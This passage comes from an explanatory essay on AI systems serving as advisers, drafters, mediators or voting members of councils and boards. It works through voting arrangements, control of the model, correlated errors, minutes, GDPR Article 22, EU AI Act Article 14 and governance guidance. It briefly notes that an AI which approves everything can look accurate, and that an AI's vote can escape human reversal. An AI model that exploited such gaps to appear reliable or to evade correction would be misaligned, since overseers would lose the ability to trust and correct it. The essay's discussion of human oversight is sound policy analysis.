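In the first arrangement, the AI advises the council and has no vote. It can change the outcome only by changing councillors' minds, but changing one mind may be enough. If any of the four councillors who rank the wall last moves it to first, the wall beats both alternatives four to three. For the wetland to win, two councillors would have to switch to it. Anyone who can alter the figures behind the AI's advice could also change the outcome, if the councillors trust those figures.

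In the second arrangement, the AI drafts one plan, which the council must accept or reject as written. Any of the three defences would pass unanimously, because the alternative is no defence. The AI, or whoever instructs it, therefore chooses the defence. No councillor can change the outcome alone, and four acting together could only reject the plan and wait for another. A right to propose amendments would return control to the majority, because any councillor could then propose the barrier.

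In the third arrangement, the AI has an equal vote on whether each design would withstand the worst flood expected in 200 years, but no vote on the final choice. A design stays on the list only if a majority approves it. Everyone approves the wall and the wetland. The councillors back the barrier by only four to three, because some fear that its gates could jam. The AI's vote against it makes the result a tie, so the barrier comes off the list. The council then chooses the wetland over the wall by four to three.

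So the AI's vote on a technical question has changed the result from the barrier to the wetland. Any of the three doubters could have saved the barrier by changing sides. The official who wrote the test could perhaps have saved it too, by asking about the worst flood in 100 years instead. The councillors may also vote dishonestly on the gates. The two who want the wetland gain if the barrier fails the test, whatever they believe. The three who want the wall have a reason to defend the barrier, because their last choice wins if it fails. An AI with no stake in the result could be the most honest voter on this question, which is the best argument for giving it a technical vote.

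### Who controls the model

In all three arrangements, whoever instructs the AI gains some of its power. The group that decides should therefore approve the AI's standing instructions and the records it can search. The group should also treat a new model as a new adviser, even if the name stays the same, as Aiden's did when its builder changed. Members in the minority need the right to ask the AI their own questions, because a majority that controls the questions can influence the answers. If the AI votes, its operators should not work for managers whose plans or pay the group reviews.

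A mediator needs an additional rule, because its operators also control the choice of drafts. Participants should be able to see the discarded drafts and put one of them, or their own text, to the vote. A representative needs its user's permission for each type of decision, and that permission should expire if the user stops checking what the representative does.

Controls inside one body do not address the risk created when many bodies use the same model. Suppose 20 towns along a river each consult an AI that has a 5% chance of missing a flaw in a popular barrier design. On average, one town will get bad advice, whether the towns use the same model or unrelated ones. With unrelated models, the chance that four or more towns get bad advice is below 2%. With a shared model, there is a 5% chance that all 20 do, and a single storm could then flood them all.

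A shared model also has an advantage, since its supplier can correct a fault for every town as soon as one town finds it. But any regulator that checks the towns' plans should use a different model, or none, because the shared one would probably miss the same flaws again.

### Disclosure, minutes and reasons

Members cannot allow for an AI adviser's bias unless they know who built the adviser, who pays for it and what those people could gain from the decision. They also need to know what it told other members in private. Online platforms can record this automatically. Gelauff and colleagues note that such platforms can log private prompts to speak and what happened next.

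Lawyers' advice on minutes doesn't necessarily rule out keeping a record of the AI's part in a decision. Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) recommends that boards delete the AI-generated material used to prepare the minutes once they have approved them as the official record. One reason for caution is that AI tools can create records that a company may later have to disclose in court. But O'Brien's *Governance, Minutes, And The Rise Of AI* (2026), which is about Canadian non-profit organisations, advises boards to keep the briefing notes and other documents they relied on.

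A board can follow both pieces of advice if it separates note-taking from advising. It can delete an automatic meeting transcript, but it should keep an AI's analysis of a takeover, just as it would keep a bank's valuation. A useful record would include the model version, the question, the documents the model received and its full answer. O'Brien adds that directors have a right to have their dissent recorded. If an AI has a vote, the minutes should record its dissent too.

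Requiring members to give reasons is harder to get right. If they have to explain only why they rejected the AI's advice, following it becomes the easier choice. If they must explain every decision, they may soon fall back on stock phrases. The group could instead take secret polls just before and just after the AI speaks. If the majority has changed, the group would have to record its reasons and confirm the decision at a later meeting.

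This is about as close as a group can get to applying the US House of Representatives' "but for" test to an adviser without a vote. It would not work if members had already consulted the AI in private. It would also miss cases where the AI confirmed a mistake that members might otherwise have corrected, as happened in the quiz teams.

### Errors and changes to the AI's rights

When an AI only advises a company's board, the directors answer for the decision. Lewis Silkin's *Faster, Smarter, Safer?* (2026) explains that British directors' duties of care and independent judgement apply in full whether a finance director or a language model wrote a board paper.

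Responsibility is less clear in the other arrangements. If a mediator's statement misrepresents the group, the organiser who chose the mediator is the natural person to answer for it. A user can answer for what she told her representative, but the company that runs it should answer for distortions the model introduces. The rules could make the people who gave a voting AI its seat responsible for its votes, since those people chose to create a vote for which nobody else answers, even though they cannot control how it is cast.

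An AI's rights can also grow without a formal decision, for instance if a divided board gets used to following the AI's advice. The rules should state who may expand the AI's rights, and should exclude its operators and any members who expect its support. A company could leave the decision to its shareholders, and a council could leave it to the legislature that gave the council its powers.

The people who decide whether an AI gets a vote need better evidence than its own recommendation of itself. One method is to have the AI cast sealed votes that do not count and compare them with later results. The trial needs many decisions, because an AI that is right only 60% of the time has a 5% chance of scoring at least 80% on 20 questions. It should also include plenty of bad proposals, because an AI that approves everything will look accurate if most proposals are good. For acquisitions and flood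 defences, the results may take years.

An AI's rights should be easier to withdraw than to extend. A simple majority of the human members could have the power to suspend the AI immediately, and its rights could expire every year unless the shareholders or legislature renewed them. But members can use this power only if they can still do the work without the AI, so they should hold some meetings without it.

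### What Article 22 of the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) already limits some decisions by AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

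Having a person make the final decision does not always avoid this rule. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman whose loan application a lender had refused after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case thought this view would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain her credit score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

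The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the judgment treats Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court gave more weight to the score's real authority than to the lender's formal authority. Article 22 may therefore apply to an AI adviser that has no vote if people nearly always follow its advice.

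Even so, Article 22 would cover little of what the six systems did, wherever they were based. It applies only to decisions about individuals, so it would not cover a share buyback or a group statement. The reviews at AAAI-26 affected individual authors, but people made those decisions and had no AI score to follow. Agents4Science came closer to being covered, because AI scores alone eliminated most of the papers, though losing a conference place may not be a significant enough effect. AESER could fall under the rule if a school used it to select pupils and the teachers simply adopted its ranking. An AI's advice on which flooded households should receive grants might also be covered, unlike the choice of a flood defence.

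The rule may change, because the European Commission has proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early draft by the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reported that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted its own position.

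The UK has replaced Article 22 with new provisions, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and lets the government specify what counts as meaningful. Ministers could use this power to decide whether a committee is meaningfully involved if it approves an AI's recommendations without reading them.

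### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system.

This requirement does not apply yet because an amending law postponed it. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law.

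The Act does not list group deliberation as a high-risk area. Among the six cases, AESER fits the list best because the Act covers systems that evaluate what students have learned, though an essay competition might not count. An EU company that gave an AI a seat like SKAI's might have to comply when the AI voted on appointments or pay, since employment is on the list. The tasks of Aiden and the AAAI-26 reviewer would mostly fall outside the list. The Habermas Machine and Habermolt would too, unless someone used them to influence how people vote in an election or referendum, which the Act lists separately.

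Article 14 is also easier to apply to an adviser than to a voter. Council members can disregard advice, but SKAI's fellow directors have no known power to reverse its vote. When the human directors are evenly divided, the AI's vote decides, which defeats any argument a company might make that they oversee the AI because they can outvote it.

### The Chartered Governance Institute's guidance

The Chartered Governance Institute, a British professional body for company secretaries and others who work in governance, published *Digital Boardroom Governance*, its guidance on AI-enabled board meetings, on 9 November 2026. The guidance describes good practice and is not law. *Digital Boardroom Governance* asks, for example, which record is authoritative if a recording, a transcript and the approved minutes differ. It also stresses that directors' duties have not changed.

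Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Governance* (2026) summarises the guidance on meetings, AI and records management, which recommends steps to take before, during and after a meeting. The guidance's seven core concepts include human oversight of AI outputs, understanding the records that technology creates, and limiting access to information to those who need it.

The guidance would be most useful to a British board with an adviser like Aiden. Limiting the adviser's access to what it needs would be stricter than the rule IHC describes for Aiden. A board with a member like SKAI could use the advice on records, but it would still have to decide who, if anyone, may oversee a fellow member's vote. The guidance addresses trustees as well as company boards, so a charity whose trustees used an AI mediator to draft a resolution could apply it. It is not aimed at conferences such as AAAI-26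 or at public deliberation.
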